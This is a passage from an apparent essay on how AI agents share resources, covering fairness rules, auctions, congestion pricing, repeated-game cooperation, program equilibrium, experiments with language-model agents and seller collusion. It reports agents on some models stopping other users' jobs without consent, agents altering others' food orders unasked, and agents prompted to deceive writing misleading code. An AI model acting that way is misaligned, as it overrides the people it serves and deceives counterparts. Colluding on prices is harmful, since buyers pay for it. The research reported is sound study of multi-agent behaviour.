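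The proof assumes that every agent has unlimited work, needs at least a little of every resource, needs them in fixed proportions and can use any fraction of a task. An agent that can either store results or recompute them has no single true proportion to report. The proof also treats the cluster as one big machine, although nine machines with one processor each couldn't run any of B's tasks. *Per-Server Dominant-Share Fairness (PS-DSF)* (2016) adapts the rule to clusters whose servers differ.

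An agent can also defeat the rule by registering extra accounts. If A registers as two agents in the nine-processor example, its total rises from 3 tasks to about 4.2, and B's falls from 2 to about 1.4.

*Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) reports a strategy that lets users get more from the rule by inflating their demands. This could happen, for example, when tasks are indivisible. Suppose A and B share ten processors and both have plenty of one-processor tasks. If both make honest requests, each gets five processors. But if B submits nine of its tasks as a single nine-processor task, B gets nine processors and A gets one, whichever goes first. An operator can prevent this by limiting task size.

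Even when every agent is honest, the scheduler has no information about what the tasks are worth. A's three tasks could be routine backups, while B's third task, which didn't fit, could be due that night.

### Paying for the night

An auction lets agents express how much a job matters. Suppose tonight's processor time is worth 10 to A and 7 to B. In a second-price auction, each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both bid what the time is worth to them, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

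Neither agent could have done better with a different bid. A would still have paid 7 if it had bid 8, and it would have lost the night if it had bid 6. B could have won by bidding 11, but it would have paid 10 for something worth 7 to it. The economist William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961. It suits agents that know nothing about one another because honest bidding is the best policy whatever the others bid. This is still true if seven agents each want one of two places, and the two highest bidders win and each pay the third-highest bid.

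Honest bidding is riskier when a job needs both a processor and memory and the operator auctions them separately. An agent may win the processor but lose the memory, and then have to pay for something it can't use. The operator can accept bids on combinations, but choosing the winning bids gets very hard as the number of combinations grows.

In 1968, the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction at Harvard in which users bid for hours on a shared machine with an artificial currency. More important projects received more of the currency. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler extended the idea to programs in essays published in 1988. A program's bid for processor time would rise while it waited, so even a low initial bid would eventually win. The machine would also charge rent for the memory that stored data occupied, and delete the data if the rent went unpaid.

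### Pricing congestion

Bidding suits a processor that the operator assigns once a night. In a second-price auction, the winner pays what the night was worth to the next-highest bidder. For a service that receives requests all day, the operator can post a price and change it with demand. A congestion price likewise charges each job for what others lose, in this case the time it makes them wait.

The queue model introduced earlier, in which the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) job lengths when the resource is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, shows how large that charge should be. If jobs take one unit of time on average, ρ of them arrive per unit of time. The total waiting that accumulates per unit of time is therefore ρ²/(1 − ρ). The derivative with respect to ρ is the waiting that one more job adds:

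added waiting = ρ/(1 − ρ) + ρ/(1 − ρ)²

The first term is the new job's own wait, and the second is the extra wait for everyone else. At 50% use, one more job adds a total of two job lengths to the other jobs' waits, and at 90% use it adds 90. If jobs take ten minutes on average, an agent that adds one to the busier queue waits an hour and a half and adds 15 hours to the other agents' combined wait. Without a congestion price, the agent has no reason to take that added wait into account.

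An operator seldom knows how much an hour's delay harms each principal, so in practice it would raise the price when the queue is too long and lower it when the queue is short. This can fail when the agents are copies of one another. If ten copies each value a slot at 5, all ten request one at a price of 4.9 and none does at 5.1. No price will get exactly three of them to request a slot, but an auction can select three by breaking ties at random.

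A price also makes nothing impossible. An agent whose principal is willing to pay can still crowd out everyone else.

### Equal budgets

Selling access can favor the richest principal, because a bid in money depends on wealth as well as need. Suppose a large company is willing to pay €50 to run a routine report tonight, while a small clinic can afford only €30 for an urgent job. An auction gives the processor to the company.

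Tomašev and colleagues respond with an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources in an auction where everyone starts with the same amount of money. Every user would receive the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for processor time, priority slots, datasets and tools. The company's agent could still outbid the clinic's tonight, but it would have less left for nights when its own work was urgent. Agents could also earn currency by giving way. If two users want the same holiday booking, one user's agent could accept payment to give it up, then spend the currency later on something that user cares about more.

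Under Dworkin's envy test, a result is fair if no user would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets tend to satisfy this test when everyone faces the same prices, because any user who preferred what someone else ended up with could have made the same purchases.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal credits, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys. They cite early evidence that stronger assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People without an agent get nothing from the auction. Because an agent has to turn its user's wishes into numbers, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval for high bids. The budgets stay equal only if users can't buy more credits with ordinary money.

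With equal budgets, agents also have a reason to lie about their needs again. Ghodsi and colleagues compared their rule with a market in which each agent starts with an equal share of every resource and can trade. On the cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB, the market uses all the processors and memory, and A runs about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6. If B then claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, memory becomes more expensive and processors become cheaper. B mainly needs processors, so it can now run 1.8 tasks, while A drops to 3.6. B's false claim moves the prices because there are only two traders, and it would hardly matter among hundreds.

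### One token budget, many agents

Paliskara and colleagues tested what happens when an operator sets only a total budget and lets the agents divide it. They used 77 scenarios across four settings, with up to five models per setting. Each scenario compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages.

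In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared one night's token budget. In one example, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Nadia needed 40 test results for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor wanted ten experiments for a paper, though the later ones would add less than the first few. Omar had 40 routine checks, and Rosa had one large job that could wait until Friday.

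All the jobs started automatically. If the agents had let them all run, the budget would have run out after a little over five hours, with every job about a third done. The agents had to stop some jobs early so that others could finish. Running all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, for example, would have used 99 million tokens. But at the start each agent knew only its own user's reasons, and stopping its own user's jobs helped everyone except that user.

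The researchers scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the best possible plan.

| Who manages the jobs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

With Opus 5, the coordinator beat the team in all 22 scenarios that the researchers could score, but with each of the other four models, the team did better in three to seven of 25 scenarios.

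As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that ever tried to change a job fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Scores tended to be lower when fewer agents took part, when they started later and when they spent more tokens on unfinished jobs. Part of this may come from the simulation, in which all the agents shared one clock. When an agent chose to wait for an hour, the hour passed for everyone, including agents that hadn't yet had a turn.

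Other agents intervened too freely. Agents on the GPT models and Qwen3.8-max stopped other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. The system let any agent cancel any job and recorded who had done it, which discouraged these takeovers but didn't prevent them. An ownership check would have prevented them, but it might also have lowered the group's score, because runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. Stopping a low-value job without its owner's consent still frees tokens for a better one.

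The most successful remedy was a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version, only the lead could change jobs. In the other, it gave advice and the agents kept their powers. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When instructed to rank jobs strictly by value per token, the lead also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

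That last comparison favours the lead, however. The lead had instructions to put tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator had instructions to do its best for everyone. The users had also told their agents to follow the lead's decisions, an instruction that rival companies might not give. Errors at the model provider also forced the researchers to discard more than half of the four-user runs in several of the Sonnet 5 tests with a lead.

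### A merge queue, a clinic and a shared dinner

In the second setting, four agents each had to repair a code change and merge it before a release deadline. They shared one or two machines for running the required tests, and there wasn't time to merge everything. In the hardest scenario, the changes needed 130 minutes on a single machine, and the agents had 105. The teams delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators.

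| Hardest merge-queue scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Separate agents | 65% | 55% |
| With a lead but no further guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Told the release manager's priorities | 97% | 67% |
| Told the priorities and to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| With a lead and the priorities | 45% | 67% |
| With a lead, the priorities and an instruction to drop the last change | 95% | 96% |

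A lead without guidance made results worse here. Telling the lead and the agents the priorities didn't reliably fix this, since Opus 5 teams with a lead still reached only 45%. When also told to drop the last change, teams with a lead reached at least 95% on both models. Without a lead, Opus 5 teams needed only a list of priorities, while Sonnet 5 teams also needed to be told which change to give up. Each figure in the last four rows comes from only four or five runs, so some of the differences among them may be due to chance.

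In the clinic test, agents moved routine appointments to fit in urgent patients. They also had to combine facts scattered over several calls, some from relatives. The table shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Model | All facts in one call: coordinator | All facts in one call: team | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: team |
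|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For three of the models, using separate agents reduced success only slightly until the facts were scattered. Missing information doesn't explain all the failures, though. When teams failed patients whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases for Opus 5 and 47% for Sonnet 5. Messages helped little, and Opus 5 teams did better without them (81.0% success compared with 69.5%), perhaps because the shared calendar and patient notes already contained what the agents needed to know.

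The fourth setting most clearly compares a rule that agents should follow with one they can't break. Groups of personal assistants placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user in each group had made a specific request. In one case, four colleagues had $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, had left a note saying two cheap side dishes were enough for him, so the others could eat properly. Following his note brought the bill to $91.90.

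Opus 5 teams honoured such requests in 44% of runs and Sonnet 5 teams in 37%, compared with 88% and 75% for coordinators. The agent that paid had nearly always been sent the request, but often hadn't seen it, because messages reached an agent only at the start of its next turn. In most runs, agents also made the requesting user's order worse, for example by adding a dish the user had declined.

The researchers first tried written house rules, which told agents to consult everyone before ordering and to get permission before changing another person's items. Success rose to 58% with Opus 5 and 61% with Sonnet 5. But agents still made unwanted changes to other people's orders, and more than 90% of these came before the affected person's agent had sent any message.

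They then had the ordering system refuse payment while the paying agent had unread messages. They tested this only on runs that had failed, so the results aren't comparable with those for the house rules. When repeated unchanged, 45.5% of these runs succeeded with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. With the payment check, 73.1% and 62.3% succeeded. Allowing only a lead agent to pay made almost no difference, since the lead could also pay without reading its messages.

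### What scripted users leave open

Some of the gap between coordinators and teams may be due to how Paliskara and colleagues chose their scenarios. For the clinic, they kept only cases in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success. This ensured the task was feasible, but it may have favoured cases that suit a single agent. The coordinator also never received the clearer booking rules that lifted the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95.3%, so it is unclear whether those teams would still beat a coordinator that had the same rules.

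The values the researchers assigned to jobs matter less. When they rescored the token-budget and merge-queue runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority, the number of scenarios the coordinator won hardly changed. Claude models judged whether agents had consented to losing a job, and nobody checked those judgments against human ones.

The simulated users followed scripts or had a language model write their replies. They described their needs honestly, and each run ended after one night or one morning. Rosa said that her job could wait until Friday, so a coordinator that ranks jobs by importance would drop it. A real user whose honesty got their job dropped every week might start calling everything urgent. That could shrink the coordinator's advantage, which depends on knowing which jobs matter.

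A quota doesn't depend on what users claim, but it can waste a lot. If each of the four researchers had received 25 million tokens, Nadia would have finished 13 of her 40 tests, Viktor 4 of his 10 experiments and Omar 13 of his 40 checks. Rosa's job, which needed 90 million, would have stopped a little over a quarter of the way through. An auction with equal credits would give Rosa a reason not to bid tonight and to save her credits for Friday, and Nadia a reason to spend heavily now. Paliskara and colleagues tried neither quotas nor prices in this setting, so how well agents would bid for a shared token budget is still unknown.

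## Agreements that hold without trust

Agents with unrelated goals can sometimes keep an arrangement even when no operator enforces it. The argument that they will do so has four premises:

1. Each agent does better under the arrangement than in open conflict.
2. The agents can see violations and trace them to whoever committed them.
3. They expect to meet again.
4. The others can punish a violator, and will.

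If all four conditions hold, an agent that breaks the arrangement gains something now and loses something later. An agent that gives the future enough weight will keep to the arrangement out of self-interest, even if it doesn't share the other agents' aims or believe anything they say.

### How patient the agents must be

In the slowdown version of the processor example, an agent gets 10 if it runs alone, 2 if both run and 0 if it waits. Suppose A and B alternate nights until one of them breaches the agreement, and both run every night from then on. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on each night's payoff relative to the night before. A payoff of 10 tomorrow is then worth 10δ tonight, and the same payoff the night after is worth 10δ².

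B has something to gain from a breach only on A's nights. If B waits, it gets 0 tonight, 10 tomorrow, 0 the night after and so on, which is worth

10δ + 10δ³ + 10δ⁵ + … = 10δ/(1 − δ²)

If B runs, it gets 2 tonight and every night afterwards, which is worth 2/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good when 10δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/4.

The weight δ also accounts for the chance that the agents won't meet again. If an agent values every night equally but has only a one-in-four chance each night of meeting the other again, its δ is 1/4. Such a pair shares the processor for an average of one and a third nights, so this arrangement can hold even when two agents expect very little future together.

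Larger groups need more. Suppose four agents take turns in rotation, and every agent that runs during a collision gets 1. The agent whose turn has just ended has the strongest reason to cheat, because it must sit out three nights before it runs again. Waiting is worth 10δ³/(1 − δ⁴) to it and running is worth 1/(1 − δ), so it keeps to the rotation if

10δ³ ≥ 1 + δ + δ² + δ³

This requires a δ of at least about 0.60, although the agent whose turn comes tomorrow would wait even if its δ were 0.12. With eight agents and the same payoffs, the threshold rises to about 0.94. With ten or more, agents gain no more from rotation than from permanent collisions. Shorter turns make the arrangement easier to keep, because an agent gives more weight to the next hour than to the next night.

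A known end date can break this agreement. If A and B both know that the operator will switch the processor off after night ten, neither has anything to lose by running on that night, so both run. Since both will run on night ten anyway, neither has anything to lose by breaching the agreement on night nine either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier night, back to the first. A known end date doesn't have this effect in the crash version, because there an agent would lose by running on the other's night even once.

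### The premises applied to AI agents

The first premise fails if one agent would win the conflict. Suppose A's jobs have priority, so that in a collision A gets 8 and B gets 1. A averages only 5 when the two alternate nights, so it would rather collide every night. They could still agree that A runs 17 nights in 20 and B runs the other 3, because A would then average 8.5 and B 1.5, which is more than either gets from colliding. A shift in power can therefore end an equal arrangement even if both agents reason perfectly.

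When two agents share a processor and nothing else slows it down, violations are easy to detect, because if A's job is slow, B must have run. But if A noticed only one breach in four, the δ that B needs to keep the agreement would rise from 1/4 to 2/3. In a rotation of four, the owner of a slow job can tell that another agent ran, but not which one. The others could still deter cheating by abandoning the rotation, though this would punish the innocent agents too. Tracing a breach is harder with AI agents because a principal can run one agent under several accounts or rename it after a breach.

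Many AI agents exist for only one task and never meet the same parties again, though their principals usually do. If A's principal sends a new agent each night, B can punish a breach by running its own jobs on that principal's later nights. This deters tonight's agent only if it cares about its principal's later jobs. An agent instructed only to finish tonight's job gives later nights no weight (δ = 0), however long its principal keeps sending agents.

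An agent without memory can't tell a violator from a reliable partner, but the memory can be stored outside the agent. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world built by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, language-model agents with limited lifespans wrote texts that outlasted them. Later agents could read and extend these texts, and the researchers report cooperative norms and attempts at government. A shared record of who broke an arrangement could also serve as external memory, as long as a violator can't edit it or blame someone else.

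Punishing B doesn't hurt A in the slowdown version, because once B runs every night, A does better by running too. But if blocking a violator's jobs uses up an agent's own tokens, each agent would prefer that another did it. Some agents may also be too considerate to retaliate. In the token-budget experiment, agents on Claude Opus 5 never stopped another user's job without consent. Most users would want this, but it makes such an agent's threats less credible.

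### Why bad arrangements last too

Alternation is only one of many patterns that patient agents can sustain. The general result is called the folk theorem, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong form of it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If two players are patient enough and the game has no known end, they can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure against a hostile opponent.

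In the slowdown version, an agent can always secure 2 by running every night. Together, the two agents can earn at most 10 a night. All the patterns in this table are therefore stable if the agents are patient enough.

| Pattern over ten nights | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Each runs alone on five nights | 5 | 5 |
| A runs alone on seven nights, B on three | 7 | 3 |
| Each runs alone on three nights, and nobody runs on the other four | 3 | 3 |
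| Both run every night | 2 | 2 |

The third pattern leaves the processor idle on four nights out of ten. It can last because each agent expects the other to treat using an idle night as a breach. An outdated rule against running jobs at weekends could survive in the same way. The theorem does exclude some patterns. B would not accept only one night in ten, because B would average 1 and could get 2 by fighting.

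The theorem also doesn't account for anyone outside the game, so it applies equally to sellers who use the same threats to keep prices high. The theorem shows that agents can sustain a good arrangement, but not that they will find one. To find one, they need something like a calendar, a custom or a proposal they can all accept.

### What one false alarm does

Game theorists call endless punishment "grim trigger". Suppose A's job runs slowly one night because the operator is installing an update. A takes this for a breach and runs every night from then on. B does the same, and both drop from an average of 5 to 2 for good, although neither had broken the rule. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each night, the alternation has a 63% chance of ending within 100 nights and a 97% chance within a year.

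A much milder punishment deters just as well. After a breach, both agents run on the violator's next night and then return to the calendar. If B breaks the rule, it gains 2 on A's night and loses 8 on its own, so it gains nothing overall if 8δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/4, the same threshold as before. Endless punishment repeats this gain and loss every two nights, which leaves the threshold unchanged. With the milder rule, a 1% chance of a false alarm lowers each agent's average from 5 to about 4.97.

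But both agents must know that a punishment is under way. If B didn't see the false alarm, it will mistake A's retaliation for a new breach and retaliate on A's next night. A will then do the same to B, and the feud can go on indefinitely. A log that both can read prevents this, because both then know whether there was an alarm.

In a larger group, the log also has to show whom to punish. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the theorem to games in which players see only a noisy public signal of what the others did. Its main condition is that there are patterns of play in which one player's deviation affects the signal differently from any other player's. Suppose agents A, B and C can see only the total load on a processor. If B's and C's jobs add the same load, A cannot tell which of them cheated. If B's jobs mostly use memory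 and C's mostly use processor time, a log of both resources would show which one did.

### Substitutes for a shared future

Retaliation can't deter an agent that will never meet the others again, but the agent may still keep an agreement if something else would leave it worse off for breaking it. Five mechanisms can do this, and each depends on someone being able to verify something.

| Device | What a violator loses | What someone must verify |
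|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Cooperation from later partners | That the record is true and belongs to this agent |
| Deposit | Money it has already handed over | Whether a breach took place |
| Contract executed by code | A payment that the code makes automatically | That the data the code reads match what happened |
| Mediator | Its share of the arrangement that the mediator runs | The mediator's rule, and who has delegated to it |
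| Program equilibrium | The other program's cooperation | That the published program is the one that runs |

Reputation lets agents punish a cheater even if it has never cheated them. If B cheats A and then moves to a processor that it shares with C, C can look up B's record and refuse to take turns. But C's own record may then show that it ran on nights that were B's turn, which looks like cheating to anyone who doesn't know what B had done. The record therefore has to include some of the partner's history, which makes it longer and harder to interpret. The record is also useless if B can come back under a new name and strangers treat newcomers well.

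A deposit is a fine that the agent pays in advance and gets back if it behaves. It works even on agents that will disappear tomorrow, and it makes new names cost money, since each needs its own deposit. The less often someone checks for breaches, the larger the deposit must be. If the holder reads the logs only every ten nights, B could run on all five of A's nights and gain 10, so the deposit must exceed 10. Deposits exclude principals who can't afford them, and a dishonest holder can invent a breach and keep the money.

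A contract executed by code could make any agent that runs on the other's night pay the other 3. A breach would then leave B with −1, so B would wait. The code can read a job log, but it can't determine whether B's job was a real emergency. It can also take money only from an account it controls, so such a contract usually needs a deposit. A would also get 5 from a collision on its own night (2 from the job and 3 from B), so it might prefer a collision if its own job were worth little that night.

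A mediator chooses on behalf of the agents that delegate to it. Suppose A and B must decide whether to delegate before they know whose night it is. If both do, the mediator tosses a coin and runs one job. If only one does, the mediator runs that agent's job whatever the other does. When B delegates, A can expect 5 from delegating and only 2 from running its own job. When B doesn't, A loses nothing by delegating. So delegating is never the worse choice, even on a single night. The mediator works here because the loser of the toss has already given up control of its job, whereas a signal would only recommend an action.

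### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each principal submits a program that chooses an action after reading the other program's source code. The programs are in equilibrium if neither principal could do better by submitting a different program.

Suppose A and B submit programs before a public coin toss decides which of them may run that night. Each program obeys the toss if the other program's text is identical to its own. If the texts differ, it runs regardless of the toss. If both agents submit this program, each earns 5 on average. If B submits anything else, A's program always runs, and B gets at most 2. This works even if the agents never meet again, because the punishment comes on the same night as the breach.

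Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for this setting. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure against hostile opponents. That again includes lopsided and wasteful arrangements.

Checking for identical text is simple but fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents using this check will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, even if both would otherwise have cooperated. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more robust. It searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if one of them shows that its opponent will cooperate with it.

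Two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each first needs proof that the other will cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both DupocBots cooperate". If a short enough proof of it exists, both programs will find that proof and cooperate, so the statement will be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The 2016 paper gives a version of the theorem for programs that can't search forever.

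The same logic can also work against cooperation. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, yet two CupodBots defect against each other, according to a table of outcomes in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, a program can cooperate without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulate its opponent and respond to the result. If that probability is 5%, the chain ends after 20 levels on average. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) mentions an argument by Caspar Oesterheld, who devised this approach, that it takes less computation than searching for proofs.

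### How much an agent has to see

An agent cannot read a language model's weights and prove things about them the way it can with a short program. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that get only partial information about each other. Their eight programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would want to cooperate with.

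When programs required 80% confidence, they all defected in equilibrium if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every population reached it in simulations where more successful programs spread. Programs that required 50% confidence needed only 7% or 14%, depending on the kind of information, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact numbers depend on the choice of programs. The single sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic and disappears under the opposite assumption.

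Language models can instead write short programs that play for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models can read such programs. The researchers asked 12 models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% of the time with every name in the code scrambled. An agent with that error rate will sometimes misjudge whether to cooperate.

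Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games and revise them over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous program. They told some agents to maximise their payoff honestly, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their payoff. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and wrote code meant to mislead them, but did not earn much more than the agents they played against. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the other game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents told simply to maximise their payoff took over.

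The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents were mostly adapting to what they had seen the opponent do. The later rounds therefore looked more like ordinary repeated play than program equilibrium.

### Which mechanisms work for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same agents. They used six model set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The agents played four social dilemmas:

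- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a public goods game with three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other.

Every agent was told to maximise its own points. Every combination of models was run three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the repeated games, agents were told that there was an 80% chance of another round and were shown the last three rounds. In the reputation setting, agents changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a rule, the agents voted, and the winning proposal took effect.

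The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the partner's record and its past partners' records | 23% | – |
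| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. The large gains in the last column come from users dropping models that used the mechanisms badly. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes identified delegating to the mediator as its best option but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Even when all four premises hold, an agent may fail to act on them.

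Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation, although repetition and reputation do so only if the game is likely enough to continue. The differences in the table therefore come from how the models behaved. The researchers also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, as one would expect from the folk theorem.

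Reputation did worst because the models used the records poorly. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, so they did punish defection. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. With these models, an agent could therefore gain by discarding even a good reputation and starting again under a new name. Reputation also worked slightly better when the game was less likely to continue, contrary to the patience argument.

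Changing the chance of another round to 70% or 90% made little difference in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With this experiment's payoffs (2 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection and 3 for a lone defector), grim trigger sustains cooperation whenever that chance is at least 50%. All the values tested met this threshold, so the result doesn't mean that the models ignored the future.

Contracts may have done best partly because the software recorded every action correctly and made every payment, so no agent could dispute the facts or refuse to pay. Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting.

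### What the prompt contributes

An agent's instructions can determine whether it considers the future. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, using agents on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, agents bid for a resource, and each paid its bid and received a proportional share. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, the equilibrium of a single round is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half the resource, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each, but their net gain rises to 0.9. This is a social dilemma because an agent that knew the other would bid 0.1 could increase its net gain to 1.2 by bidding about 0.35.

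Agents instructed to maximise only their current-round payoff settled on the single-round equilibrium. Those instructed to maximise their total over many rounds recognised that the game was repeated but changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they had started. When the prompt didn't mention the time horizon, the agents' behaviour was unstable.

The agents cooperated reliably and approached the best joint outcome when given a fourth prompt, which explained that everyone would gain if all bids fell by the same factor. It also advised them to signal with a low bid, match the other side's low bids and punish exploitation with a high bid in the next round. Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation to prompts that cover several rounds and make clear that one agent's gain need not be another's loss. They also find that the agents often appealed to fairness in their written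 reasoning. But the prompt had also given the agents the arrangement and the punishment, so the result shows that they could carry out such a plan and is much weaker evidence that they would have devised it. The agents in CoopEval got no such advice and reached 59% of the possible gain in repeated play.

In a second game, agents chose quantities, and each agent's output reduced what the others earned per unit. Two agents gradually cut their output from 5 to 3.75, the best joint outcome. The researchers then made one of them produce 5.625 for a round. The other retaliated by returning to 5, then went back to 3.75 as soon as its opponent cut back. Cooperation can survive false alarms when punishment is this brief and forgiving. The agents knew when the game would end, and one raised its output to 4.5 in the second-last round and 5.25 in the last. Cooperation therefore broke down, but much later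 than the theory predicts for perfectly rational players.

In groups of more than two, agents that saw each other's individual choices learned to cooperate, while agents that saw only the total behaved erratically and never came close to the best joint outcome, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs. An operator that publishes only total demand may therefore prevent agents from keeping an agreement they could have kept if they had seen each agent's demand.

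## Markets: when coexistence becomes collusion

An arrangement among sellers can be stable and peaceful but bad for everyone who buys from them. When two sellers avoid a price war, the extra money they earn comes from their customers, whereas two agents that take turns on a processor avoid collisions that would have helped nobody.

### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

The standard model is Bertrand competition, in which sellers offer the same product and the one with the lowest price gets every customer. Suppose sellers A and B each pay 10 for a unit. Every day, 100 customers each want one unit and will pay up to 20 for it. If A and B charge the same price, each gets 50 customers.

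At a price of 20, each seller earns 500 a day. If B cuts its price to 19.99, it gets all 100 customers and earns 999, while A earns nothing. A then has a reason to charge 19.98, and the cuts continue until the price is barely above 10 and neither seller earns much.

If B cuts its price and A responds by charging 10 from then on, B gains 499 on the first day and loses 500 on every later day. B therefore does better keeping its price at 20 if δ, the measure of its patience, is at least about 1/2. With n sellers, the threshold is about 1 − 1/n, or 0.75 for four sellers and 0.875 for eight. With two sellers, even a two-day price war would deter a cut if δ is above about 0.62.

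The speed of the response also matters. If A checks B's price once a week, B earns 3,493 in extra profit over the seven days. If A's software checks every minute, B gains about 0.35 before A reacts. A public list of prices helps customers find the cheapest seller, but it can also make undercutting almost worthless.

At a price of 10, the customers together get 1,000 a day more in value than they pay. At 20, that 1,000 goes to the sellers instead. High prices can also destroy value. If half the customers would pay at most 14, a price of 20 would still be the most profitable, but those customers would stop buying. Compared with a price of 10, buyers would lose 700 a day, sellers would gain 500, and the other 200 would be lost.

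### Agreeing, matching and dividing

Sellers collude explicitly when they communicate and agree, for example when A proposes a price floor of 20 and B accepts. They collude tacitly when each keeps its price high because it expects the other to respond to a cut, although neither has proposed anything.

Identical prices don't prove collusion, because two sellers in a price war may also end up charging the same price. To tell collusion from competition, an observer needs to know the sellers' costs and what happens after one of them cuts its price.

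Sellers can also divide the market by product, area or type of customer. If A sells only drinks and B sells only snacks, each can charge a monopoly price without having to match the other's prices. This is domain separation at the buyers' expense. The arrangement is easy to monitor, because A only has to notice whether B has started selling drinks.

### From learning programs to language models

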